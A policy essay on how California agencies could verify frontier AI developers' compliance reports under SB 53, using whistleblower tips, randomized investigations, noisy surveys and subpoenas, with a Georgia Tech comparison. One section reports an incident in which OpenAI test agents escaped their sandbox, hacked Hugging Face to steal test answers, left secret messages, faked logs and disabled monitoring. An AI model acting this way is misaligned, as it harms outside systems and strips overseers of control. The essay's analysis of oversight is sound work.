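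*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a model of this kind to estimate how likely large conspiracies are to fail over time. Its parameters were estimated from known scandals, which probably overstates how likely people are to talk, because secrets that nobody exposed are left out. The formula also assumes that disclosures are independent events, which they rarely are inside one company. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper using the same approach, states this assumption explicitly.

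Fear can silence all of a company's witnesses at once. Suppose that in half of all companies each witness has a 10% chance of speaking, while in the other half a recent dismissal has frightened everyone into silence. The average witness still has a 5% chance of speaking. But fifty witnesses now give only a 50% chance of a tip, and five hundred would give no more, because adding witnesses makes no difference in the frightened companies. With five witnesses, shared fear lowers the chance of a tip only slightly, from 23% to 20%. Assuming that witnesses act independently is therefore most misleading when officials take comfort from a large number of silent staff.

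Shared loyalty has the same effect. If everyone on a team believes their company is more careful than its rivals, they may all decide that exposing a false summary would do more harm than good. A shared mistake has this effect too. If fifty employees rely on a dashboard that wrongly shows that a test ran, almost certainly none of them will report that it didn't. In practice, n is also smaller than a staff list suggests, since few employees see both the facts and the filing.

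A larger group produces more mistaken tips as well. Suppose each employee who has seen a report has a 5% chance of sending a tip if it is false and a 0.4% chance of wrongly complaining if it is accurate. If 10% of reports are false and five such employees have seen this one, at least one tip means a 56% chance that it is false. With fifty employees the chance is only 36%, because many more people could have misunderstood something. Silence from a larger group is stronger evidence that the report is accurate. The chance that it is false is 8% if none of five employees sends a tip, and 1% if none of fifty does. For a large team, the office should therefore pay attention to how many people wrote independently, since in this example a false report would draw two or three tips from fifty employees on average and an accurate one would usually draw none.

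Employees also consider what their colleagues are likely to do. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) modelled an offender who may harm several people, each of whom knows only about the offence against her. When the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains, he has a reason to commit fewer offences. A victim can therefore infer that others are less likely to have anything to report, yet she wants to come forward only if others will too. In the model, this conflict can make accusations almost worthless as evidence and leave offences common. One remedy they propose is a lighter punishment.

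*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) models courts that add up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. This resembles a case in which five employees each dispute a different statement by the same company, but not one in which several engineers all saw the same false sentence. The model gives officials a reason to judge each discrepancy separately rather than conclude that at least one of the five employees must be right. However, its result depends on severe punishment, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is hardly severe.

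### Mistaken and malicious tips

The value of a tip depends heavily on the chance that an accurate report draws one. In the first example, raising that chance from 2% to 10% cut the value of a tip from 63% to 25%. Lowering it from 2% to 0.5% would raise the value to 87%.

Most false tips from AI companies will probably be honest mistakes, because the work is divided among many teams. The R-7 engineer, for example, would be wrong if an outside firm had already tested the model. An agency can expect more of these mistakes when an employee infers from a missing record that something did not happen than when she reports something she saw.

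A tip can be true even if the tipster wants to damage a manager who blocked her promotion or to delay a rival team's launch. An employee may also hold a grudge against her manager because he ignored her warning. Officials should treat a grudge as a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the tipster's word.

Documents are the most useful evidence of this kind. A document's value depends on how much more likely the agency would be to receive it if the report were false than if it were accurate. Suppose an authentic deployment log showing a two-week gap is ten times as likely to turn up when the summary is false. After the first tip, the odds that the summary was false were 30 to 18. The log raises them to 300 to 18, a probability of 94%. A log that would look the same whether the summary was false or accurate leaves the probability at 63%, however official it appears. An angry email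 about "cutting corners" may be nearly as useless, because people also write such emails at companies whose reports are accurate.

First-hand knowledge leaves fewer opportunities for error. An evaluator who ran a test can be wrong about the result, and a colleague who only heard about it can both repeat that mistake and misunderstand what she heard. The colleague may still be worth contacting if she can name the evaluator.

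A second source adds weight only if they know something independently. If the engineer tells three friends about the gap and each of them writes to the state, officials have four letters that all rest on the engineer's observation. An evaluator who has never met the engineer and reports that his team received R-7 only on 20 April adds much more. The agency can test for independence by asking each person how they know and by looking for details that appear in only one tip.

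### Why an agency should sometimes act without a tip

An agency that takes a tip seriously will usually want to investigate, but the investigation can expose the person who sent it. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel developed a theory of this problem. Their working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), sets out the full model, and the final version appeared as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).

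The model has three players. In terms of a compliance report, they are a manager who may break the law, an employee who knows whether he has, and an agency that knows only what the employee tells it. The agency has no way to verify her message before it decides whether to step in. The game then runs as follows:

1. The agency commits to a policy. It will investigate with one probability if the employee accuses the manager and with a lower probability if she does not.
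2. The manager decides whether to break the law, and threatens to punish the employee if investigators arrive.
3. The employee decides what to tell the agency.
4. The agency investigates or stays away. The manager never sees the employee's message, but he does see the investigators.

If the agency investigates only after an accusation, the manager knows that the employee talked when investigators arrive. He can therefore threaten her with something terrible if she talks. He loses almost nothing by making the threat, because it keeps her silent and he never has to carry it out. The agency doesn't investigate, and it never learns that he broke the law.

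The agency can solve this by also investigating some companies that nobody has accused. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that his engineer has written to the agency. If the agency acts only on tips, the arrival of investigators raises that to 100%. If it investigates after every tip and also investigates a random 20% of the remaining companies, their arrival raises it to only 36%. If he punished her, he would now often be punishing an engineer who had said nothing, and he would lose a good employee and perhaps face a lawsuit, so he has more reason not to retaliate.

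Promises of anonymity do not solve the problem when few people know the secret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite experiments in which people were no more willing to report through anonymous channels than through channels that recorded their names. They attribute this to the fact that a wrongdoer can often guess who talked.

In the model, the employee's protection depends on the ratio between the investigation rates for accused companies and for other companies. Investigating 50% of accused companies and 10% of the others protects her as well as investigating 100% and 20%, with half as many investigations. The best policy in the simplest version of the model therefore leaves some accusations uninvestigated. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that this would look suspicious, and suggest that a government could choose to act on every complaint. An agency responsible for catastrophic risk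 would have little choice but to do so. To protect employees, it would then have to carry out more checks that no tip had prompted, which could include planned audits.

The questions investigators ask can also give an informant away. If officials visit a developer on a supposedly random check and ask only about R-7's first two weeks, the manager will know what the officials have been told. They would do better to ask every developer for the launch and testing dates of several models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar precaution for interviews, in which all employees visit the inspectors for the same length of time so that a long visit doesn't draw suspicion to anyone. The paper acknowledges that this may be impractical at a company with 100,000 employees. At a frontier developer, an agency could limit the interviews to the staff who worked on a particular model.

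Some British evidence fits the theory. Until about 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which checked the accounts of publicly owned companies, investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then began reviewing between 180 and 270 companies a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors felt safer reporting their clients once an investigation no longer implied that someone had complained. They call the case suggestive because European countries were changing their accounting standards in the same period, which could also have led to complaints.

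### What complaint numbers can and cannot show

The Attorney General's yearly count of tips will not by itself show how many compliance reports are false. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under any single policy, the same complaint rate can occur at any level of wrongdoing, from none to universal. Every company could be breaking the law without a single complaint if employees are afraid, and honest companies could attract plenty of complaints if many employees are malicious.

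Changes in the number of complaints can show more, provided the agency raises both rates of investigation in the same proportion, for example from 50% and 10% to 100% and 20%. The employee's cover stays the same, so in the model her message changes only if the manager's behaviour does. If the share of companies facing complaints then falls from 30% to 20%, at least 10% of companies must have stopped breaking the law. This holds even if some employees lie. The paper recommends first making it safe enough for people to complain, then investigating more often without reducing that safety.

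California could not reliably use this method on its own developers, because it requires many similar companies and only a handful of developers are large enough to file internal-use summaries. With so few companies, one tip more or less would greatly change the result. The warning still applies, though. If tips fall after a well-publicised dismissal, reports may have become more accurate or employees may have become more afraid, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

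### Adding noise to survey answers

A survey can give employees similar cover without an investigation. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Outside working hours, interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers from two of its factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

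The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer recorded the worker's answer. In the version with noise, the system kept every "yes" but changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and the interviewer explained this beforehand. If a recorded "yes" leaked, the worker could say the system had produced it. The researchers call this method hard garbling.

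| Type of harassment | Reported in the basic survey | Increase with noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) | 1.5 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) | 1.2 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) | 1.1 |

These increases exclude the artificial "yes" answers. The percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because few workers reported either in the basic survey. Even so, the increases are about four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis covers 2,143 workers, after the researchers dropped 101 interviews by someone who had not followed the procedure and one with a worker under 18.

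Two other changes had much smaller effects, and neither effect was statistically significant in the main comparison. Some interviewers first chatted with workers about family and hobbies to build trust, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Not asking for the team is a form of anonymity, so this result fits the theory's doubts about anonymity, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

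Confusion about the noise does not seem to explain the result. About 9% of the workers in the noise group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' harassment answers as "no", the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained significant. The noise group was also no more likely to say "yes" to a later sensitive question that everyone answered without noise. But the script also told workers that it was "safe to report an issue", and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that this reassurance may explain part of the increases.

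Nobody checked whether the additional reports were true. The researchers assume that workers did not invent harassment, which is plausible given the stigma. They did test for one motive to lie. Workers with enough schooling to become supervisors might gain if a supervisor were removed, so the researchers compared them with workers who had less schooling and found no consistent difference. AI employees might have stronger reasons to answer dishonestly if a high score could delay a rival team's launch.

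The factory study also gives a rough idea of how much misconduct can go unreported. The researchers used workers' answers to the surveys without noise to calculate that the company's own complaint channels would have revealed threats against 3.7% of workers, physical harassment of about 1% and sexual harassment of 1.9%. The estimated rates from the surveys with noise were 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. If those estimates are right, the channels would have revealed between about a sixth and just over a quarter of the cases, depending on the type. The share could be very different for false compliance reports, but a survey of AI staff could estimate it in the same way.

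Harassment victims were usually the only ones in their team. When one worker in a team reported harassment, the chance that another did was between 8% and 17%, depending on the type. A rule that required two complainants would have missed most of the affected teams. An AI agency that waited for a second source before looking into a tip could miss real problems in the same way, since only one engineer may have seen the relevant log.

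### The method applied to AI staff

Suppose an independent body asks 1,000 employees of a frontier developer, "Do you know of a materially false statement in the company's reports to government this year?" The system turns 20% of the "no" answers into "yes". At the end, 28% of the recorded answers are "yes". If x is the share of employees who really answered "yes", then

0.28 = x + 0.20 × (1 − x), so x = (0.28 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 10%

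Of 1,000 employees, 100 answered "yes" and 900 answered "no", but the system recorded 180 of the "no" answers as "yes". Anyone who obtained the records would find 280 employees marked "yes", only 36% of whom had given that answer.

The 10% is the share of employees who say they know of a false statement, not the share of reports that are false. All 100 could be thinking of the same sentence, and all 100 could be mistaken about it. The survey also can't identify that sentence. It is most useful for judging what a lack of tips means. If 100 people say they know of a false statement and the state has received no tips, the lack of tips is very weak evidence that this company's reports are accurate.

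The system has to add the noise. An older technique, randomised response, leaves this to employees. Each secretly rolls a die and, if it lands on certain numbers, says "yes" whatever the truth. A nervous employee can ignore the die and say "no" every time, and if everyone does that, a "yes" again exposes the person who gives it. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that for this reason the technique is no better than asking directly, but found in laboratory experiments that noise added by the system is better. However, employees have to trust whoever runs the system, and staff who have seen their employer inspect colleagues' phones are unlikely to trust a survey that the employer runs itself.

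### Small teams

The estimate becomes unreliable when few people answer. With 1,000 employees and a true share of 10%, the noise typically moves the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points either way. With 100 employees, it moves the estimate by nearly 5 points, and with 10 employees, by about 15.

If one person in a team of ten answers "yes" and the system happens to change none of the other nine answers, the recorded share of "yes" answers is 10% and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −12.5%. If the system changes three of them, the estimate is 25%. Even if nobody on the team knew of anything false, the system would record three or more "yes" answers about a third of the time. An agency that investigated every team with three or more would waste much of its effort on people with nothing to report.

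Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Their system marked two answers in every ten for recording as "yes", whatever the worker said. In the team of ten with one genuine "yes", the system records three "yes" answers, or two if it had already marked that person. The typical error falls from about 15 points to 5.

But a fixed amount of noise gives a small team less protection. If the manager knows that the system adds exactly two "yes" answers and he sees three, he knows that at least one person on his team complained. Boudreau and colleagues accept this weakness because they thought a real leak unlikely, but they say that independent noise may be better where leaks are a serious danger. Leaks are a serious danger for the dozen people who worked on a dangerous-capability test. The body running the survey could protect them by publishing one figure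 for the whole company and keeping the team results to itself, but then officials would have no indication of which report to examine.

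## How an agency turns a tip into proof

Suppose the R-7 engineer sends the California Attorney General's office her two dates, the sentence from the draft summary and her message of 9 April. That gives the office good reason to suspect a false statement. To win a penalty, the office would generally have to persuade a court that, more likely than not, the company sent that sentence to the state and the sentence was false and material. It would also have to answer any claim that the company acted in good faith. Much of the evidence is in files the engineer can't open.

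### Intake and the first comparison

The Attorney General has a whistleblower hotline and an online complaint form. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has its own portal, where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, as LawAI explains. If a call is about a false compliance report, his own office is the obvious choice, because no other agency can sue under SB 53.

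California's Labor Code requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, but not during any investigation that follows. The office therefore needs to work out how to protect the engineer before it contacts the company. An investigator should ask her how she knows each fact, who else could know it, whom she has told and which details would identify her. The office can then store her name separately and give the rest of the team only the facts.

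Her message of 9 April is her best evidence and the most dangerous to use. Only she and the head of evaluations may know it exists, so quoting it would effectively identify her. An investigator could more safely ask the company for all messages about the testing of several models that spring. The company would then hand over her message among hundreds of others.

Next, the office has to compare her claim with the summary the state actually received. If the company changed the sentence to "We tested every model before wide internal release", the case may end there. But the Office of Emergency Services holds the summary, under the need-to-know rule described earlier. If that office won't share it, the Attorney General could demand the company's copy, but that would alert the company. Tips about unreported incidents are easier to check, especially in Illinois, where the Attorney General will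 receive the incident reports too.

### Demanding records

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General investigate suspected violations of state law by issuing subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, and by demanding written answers to questions. If a company refuses, he can ask a court to order it to comply. He doesn't have to prove a violation first, but a judge may reject a demand that is too vague or has little to do with the investigation. A tip that names a database and a month makes the demand much easier to defend.

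SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services none of these powers, though it lets the Office pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. LawAI adds that the Office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An official who noticed that two summaries contradicted each other could ask the company why, but would need the Attorney General's help if the company declined to answer.

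The Office receives companies' claims, but the Attorney General has most of the power to verify them. This division complicates the approach in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide describes trusting companies to manage risk while government bodies verify their claims.

The first demand should be that the company preserve its records, since a routine clean-up could delete an access log before anyone asks for it. For R-7, the office would then want:

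- launch dates and access logs for every model that staff used between April and June;
- the full test history of each model, including tests by outside firms;
- drafts of the summary, with reviewers' comments;
- messages among the people who wrote and approved it.

The company will probably object to part of this list. It may say that some messages contain legal advice, that the logs reveal trade secrets or that the whole demand is too broad. These disputes can last for months, and the company may file another summary in the meantime.

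An unreported or badly described incident calls for different questions. Arnold and Llerena list many of them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), an analysis of the Hugging Face attack, including how the company detected the incident, how long it took to contain it, and whether anything similar had happened before. The states' short incident reports would rarely answer these questions, so an official would usually have to demand the answers separately.

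Logs may matter more than witnesses in some of these cases. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. If nobody read a monitor's alert, the agency would have to find it in the logs because no employee would remember it.

### Questioning staff and testing innocent explanations

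Documents show what happened more reliably than why it happened, so the office would also interview the people involved. It might start with the evaluator who received R-7, then interview the person who drafted the summary, and finally the head of evaluations. By then the investigators would know what he had read and when, so he could not easily tell them that nobody had raised the problem.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, so the evaluator can be covered without having sent a tip. LawAI points out that outside evaluation firms have no equivalent protection if they cooperate. Former employees can be particularly useful witnesses because they no longer depend on the company for their pay, though they may still own its shares or hope to work for one of its partners.

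The investigators should then try to prove the engineer wrong by checking each innocent explanation described earlier. A lawyer can request the files but will usually need a specialist to interpret them, for example to judge whether R-7 was similar enough to its predecessor for the company to reuse the earlier results.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many such specialists either office has. The Office of Emergency Services runs its SB 53 portal through its cybersecurity centre, so it has access to some security expertise. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, now works there. The Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, but that list doesn't show whether an engineer advised them. LawAI recommends that both offices obtain specialist expertise and work closely together. The Attorney General can also hire expert witnesses for a lawsuit, but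 he would benefit from their advice much earlier, when his staff are deciding which logs to demand.

### Correction, penalty or lawsuit

If the company honestly overlooked R-7, it should correct its summary and better track which models staff are using. SB 53 gives neither office an express power to order a correction, but a company facing a subpoena has good reason to agree to one. The office would still want the correction in writing, in case the company repeated the error.

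A penalty requires a lawsuit or a settlement. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the Attorney General may sue for the money. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that:

- fail to publish or send a required document;
- make a prohibited false statement;
- fail to report an incident; or
- break their own framework.

The Office of Emergency Services can't impose a fine, and the engineer can't sue on the state's behalf.

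New York's RAISE Act also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but the cap rises to $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, that is up to $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

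The Commission also has stronger powers to obtain evidence than California's Attorney General, who usually has to go to court to get a better answer from a company. The Commission can demand documents and, in some circumstances, access to the model so that experts can evaluate it. A company that responds with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules.

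### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53's reporting threshold

California has already publicly investigated one frontier developer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

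The state's emergency officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had reported any deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, so only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the attack might meet parts of that definition but doubted it met all of them. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The attack also had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest part to establish, because the attack caused little financial damage and no injuries.

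A third condition concerns testing. SB 53 excludes deception only if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on a set task, so Arnold and Llerena thought that the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in stating that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

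Evidence of deception emerged after Snow spoke. Mission Local, summarising reports from late August, wrote that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving the developer than finding a way onto the internet does. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen the altered logs in July could have given the state a reason to look again at the definition, although the question of catastrophic risk would have remained unresolved.

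It is still unclear whether OpenAI sent the Office a report. Snow's comment was about whether the law required one. KQED recounts that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but these may not have included the Office. Journalists can't settle the question with a public records request, because incident reports are exempt.

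Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A spokesperson for the Office said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. OpenAI originally opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

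### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could open an investigation without a reportable incident. He announced a formal investigation in September. Around 1 October, he served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. In a press release about the subpoena, his office invited anyone with information about the attack or similar incidents to come forward. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the attack and its response.

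On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters described the suit as the first by any state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

The state's main accusation is that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it tests its models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company in fact "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

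The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. It did tell the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

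If the state's description is right, OpenAI gave investigators a total but not the records behind it. External messages would show what the company chose to tell other people, but not when a monitor first raised an alert, who read it or what that person did next. Those facts are the most likely to prove or disprove the claim of constant oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office said unanswered questions kept it from judging the full extent of the problem. The office again asked anyone with relevant information to contact it.

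OpenAI rejects this account. Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. His statement did not address whether OpenAI's subpoena answers were complete. A company can publish a great deal and still withhold the document an investigator needs, so a judge may eventually have to compare the demands with what OpenAI handed over.

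The allegations are unproven. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, and IBTimes UK describes one claim under each. The state brought no separate claim under SB 53, but it could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim, because the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices. The complaint's opening pages accuse OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies but do not mention SB 53. That failure would be punishable under SB 53 only if the policies were part of the company's published framework.

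The older laws have several advantages for the state. Under the unfair competition law, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its penalty clause also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI develops and tests its models. The public nuisance claim rests on potential harm to many people. The state argues that the danger from unsafe tests outweighs their value to society.

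IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a misleading statement once for every person it reached, so the total can be very large for a company with millions of customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

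Even if Bonta wins, the case may reveal little about the accuracy of compliance reports. In the claims described here, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information from investigators, not of sending the Office of Emergency Services a false incident report or summary. A company could exaggerate its safeguards on its website and describe them accurately in a confidential summary, or do the opposite. SB 53 prohibits some falsehoods in both places, but investigators have to prove each one separately.

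The case does show employees another way to report a misleading statement. The unfair competition law is a state statute, so section 1102.5 should protect an employee who has reasonable cause to believe her company is breaking it. She would not have to show that the statement concerned a catastrophic risk.

### What insiders could add to the case

Much of the evidence described in the press came from OpenAI itself. The company disclosed the 80 losses of control to the Attorney General's office. The Associated Press reports that Bonta also relied on OpenAI's October announcement that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and on a research report OpenAI published a month later.

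The complaint's opening pages quote current and former OpenAI employees, but only for a general warning that people could soon lose control of advanced AI. That warning doesn't show that any particular statement by OpenAI was false. The same pages don't attribute any of the state's factual claims to a confidential source. The state may still have received a tip, since a careful investigator would use one to find documents and then cite the documents.

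The New York Times report mentioned earlier, about two employees who had warned OpenAI executives of weak monitoring, appeared on 29 September 2026, about two days before the subpoena. Bonta had already announced his investigation, so the timing doesn't show that the article prompted the subpoena. But the warnings are directly relevant to the state's claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs of trouble. Missing the signs would show that the company's monitoring was poor, and if executives read a specific warning and went ahead anyway, they also knew it was poor.

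The unfair competition law doesn't require the state to prove what executives knew, but when setting the penalty, a court can consider whether the misconduct was deliberate. Under SB 53, the same warnings could defeat a claim of good faith. Under either law, investigators would need the messages themselves, or sworn testimony from the two employees and the executives. They would then have to compare the date of each warning with the dates when OpenAI told the public its tests were under control.

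The warnings may also have been less specific than the article suggests, or executives may have responded in ways the employees didn't see. If the company assigned more engineers to monitoring after the first warning, for example, its later assurances would be easier to defend.

Outside investigators have not established what executives knew. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that the two groups agreed not to examine whether the company responded properly to what it knew. The lawsuit should give Bonta's office better access, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The case will probably be slow, and OpenAI may settle before any of this evidence becomes public.

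### The annual reports due in 2027

From January 2027, SB 53 requires two yearly reports to the legislature and the governor. The Office of Emergency Services reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General reports on the tips his office has reviewed from covered employees. Both reports must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

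These reports should give legislators their first regular evidence of whether anyone is using the system. If the Attorney General had reviewed a dozen tips about unreported incidents while the Office had reviewed no incidents, legislators would have good reason to ask both agencies to compare their files. But legislators might not be able to see this mismatch, because the Attorney General could publish the total number of tips without saying what they were about.

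A count of zero incidents would be especially easy to misread, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that what happened fell below the reporting threshold. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but if none of those cases met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, the Office of Emergency Services could accurately report zero for the same year. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months later, sometimes only after outside researchers discovered them.

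The count of tips will have gaps too. It does not have to include tips from employees outside the covered group. A tip that arrives in December may not appear until the following year's report, because the Attorney General counts only tips his office has reviewed.

Neither report has to include how many internal-use summaries the Office received or how many companies sent them, so Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance could remain unanswered even after both agencies have met their deadlines. The Office could publish how many developers filed a summary each quarter and how long companies typically took to report an incident after discovering it. The Attorney General could add how many tips led his office to demand records. The agencies would have to keep these figures broad because there are so few large developers. A table that listed each company's incidents separately could reveal which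 company was which and, in a small team, who had reported an incident.

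## What happened when insiders exposed false compliance reports in other industries

US defence contractors grade their own cybersecurity and file the score with the government, much as frontier AI developers report on themselves. In 2022 two employees of the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) sued over its cybersecurity reports. The case settled before a court decided who was right, but it left an unusually detailed public account of what the staff knew and when.

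### How defence contractors grade themselves

Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must put in place 110 security measures from a federal standard. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts some for each missing measure, such as five if it has no protection against malicious software. It cannot calculate a score until it has written a security plan that describes the computer system and how staff protect it. Since December 2020, a contractor has needed a recent score for every computer system it will use on a contract before it can win it.

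The Defense Department relies on these scores because it cannot inspect every contractor. It said in 2020 that it could not visit about 220,000 contractors every three years, according to *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), the Justice Department's case against Georgia Tech.

### A score for a system that did not exist

On 3 December 2020 Georgia Tech filed a score of 98 for its whole campus. The Justice Department alleged that there was no campus-wide system to score. Staff testified that the campus had hundreds of separate computer systems, including one in almost every research lab. The university's compliance team had instead written a model plan for a lab that used all of Georgia Tech's standard security tools, and had scored that model. Blake Penn, who led the team and helped file the score, testified that the model was a "fictitious environment". The official who approved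 the labs' real plans doubted that any lab had followed the model completely.

The team may have calculated the score correctly, but it was misleading because a reader would think it described computers in use. Rebecca Caravati, who oversaw the university's government contracts, testified that she had warned colleagues about this and that they filed the score anyway because they "wanted the money".

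The labs that the score appeared to cover included the Astrolavos Lab, which did research for the Air Force and DARPA, the military's advanced research agency, on how to identify the people behind cyberattacks. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until February 2020 and did not systematically run antivirus software until December 2021. When a compliance employee suggested installing antivirus software in 2019, the professor in charge refused, and the university let the lab rely on the campus firewall instead.

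The lab's head of IT testified that he had believed the firewall scanned for malicious software and learned only later that nobody had turned that feature on. He could not have reported the gap before then.

### What the two insiders found

Kyle Koza, a senior security engineer at Georgia Tech, came across the problem by accident in November 2021, when the lab asked him to open one of its servers to the internet. According to *Complaint* (Craig and Koza, 2022), he noticed that the required security software was missing and asked the lab to install it. The lab's system administrator replied that the lab had an exemption, but Koza checked with the compliance team and found that it didn't.

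He told his manager, Christopher Craig, who oversaw the university's cybersecurity staff, and contacted Caravati. In December she suspended billing on the lab's contract, writing that an invoice sent during a known violation could count as a false claim. Within days the lab installed the software it had resisted for two years. The insiders say the university resumed billing before it had fixed all the problems.

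Craig and Koza also said that the university's compliance staff let each lab's administrator choose the evidence and took the administrator's word for anything they couldn't verify. One lab's plan listed a disk encryption program as protection against malicious software, which disk encryption does not provide. The federal standard requires systems to "terminate (automatically) user sessions", and the insiders say some plans treated the word in brackets as optional. One compliance employee became so uneasy that he insisted on certifying only that the measures he had documented were "implemented", not that the project was "compliant".

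The insiders raised these concerns internally for several months before they sued. According to the National Law Review, they alleged retaliation, saying that Craig received a poor performance review and that the university forced Koza to resign.

Koza's discovery was about missing software, but the most damaging evidence about the score of 98 came from other people. The Justice Department quoted testimony from Penn, who knew how his team had produced the score; a colleague, who had written the model plan; and Caravati, who knew about the warnings. An AI investigation could also benefit when different people know different things. The R-7 engineer might lead officials to the people who wrote the summary even if she never saw the final version.

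### How the False Claims Act let them sue

Craig and Koza could sue without first persuading an agency to open a case, because the False Claims Act, a federal law dating from the Civil War, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The lawsuit starts in secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If the government recovers money, the insider receives a share, usually 15–25% when the department has joined the case.

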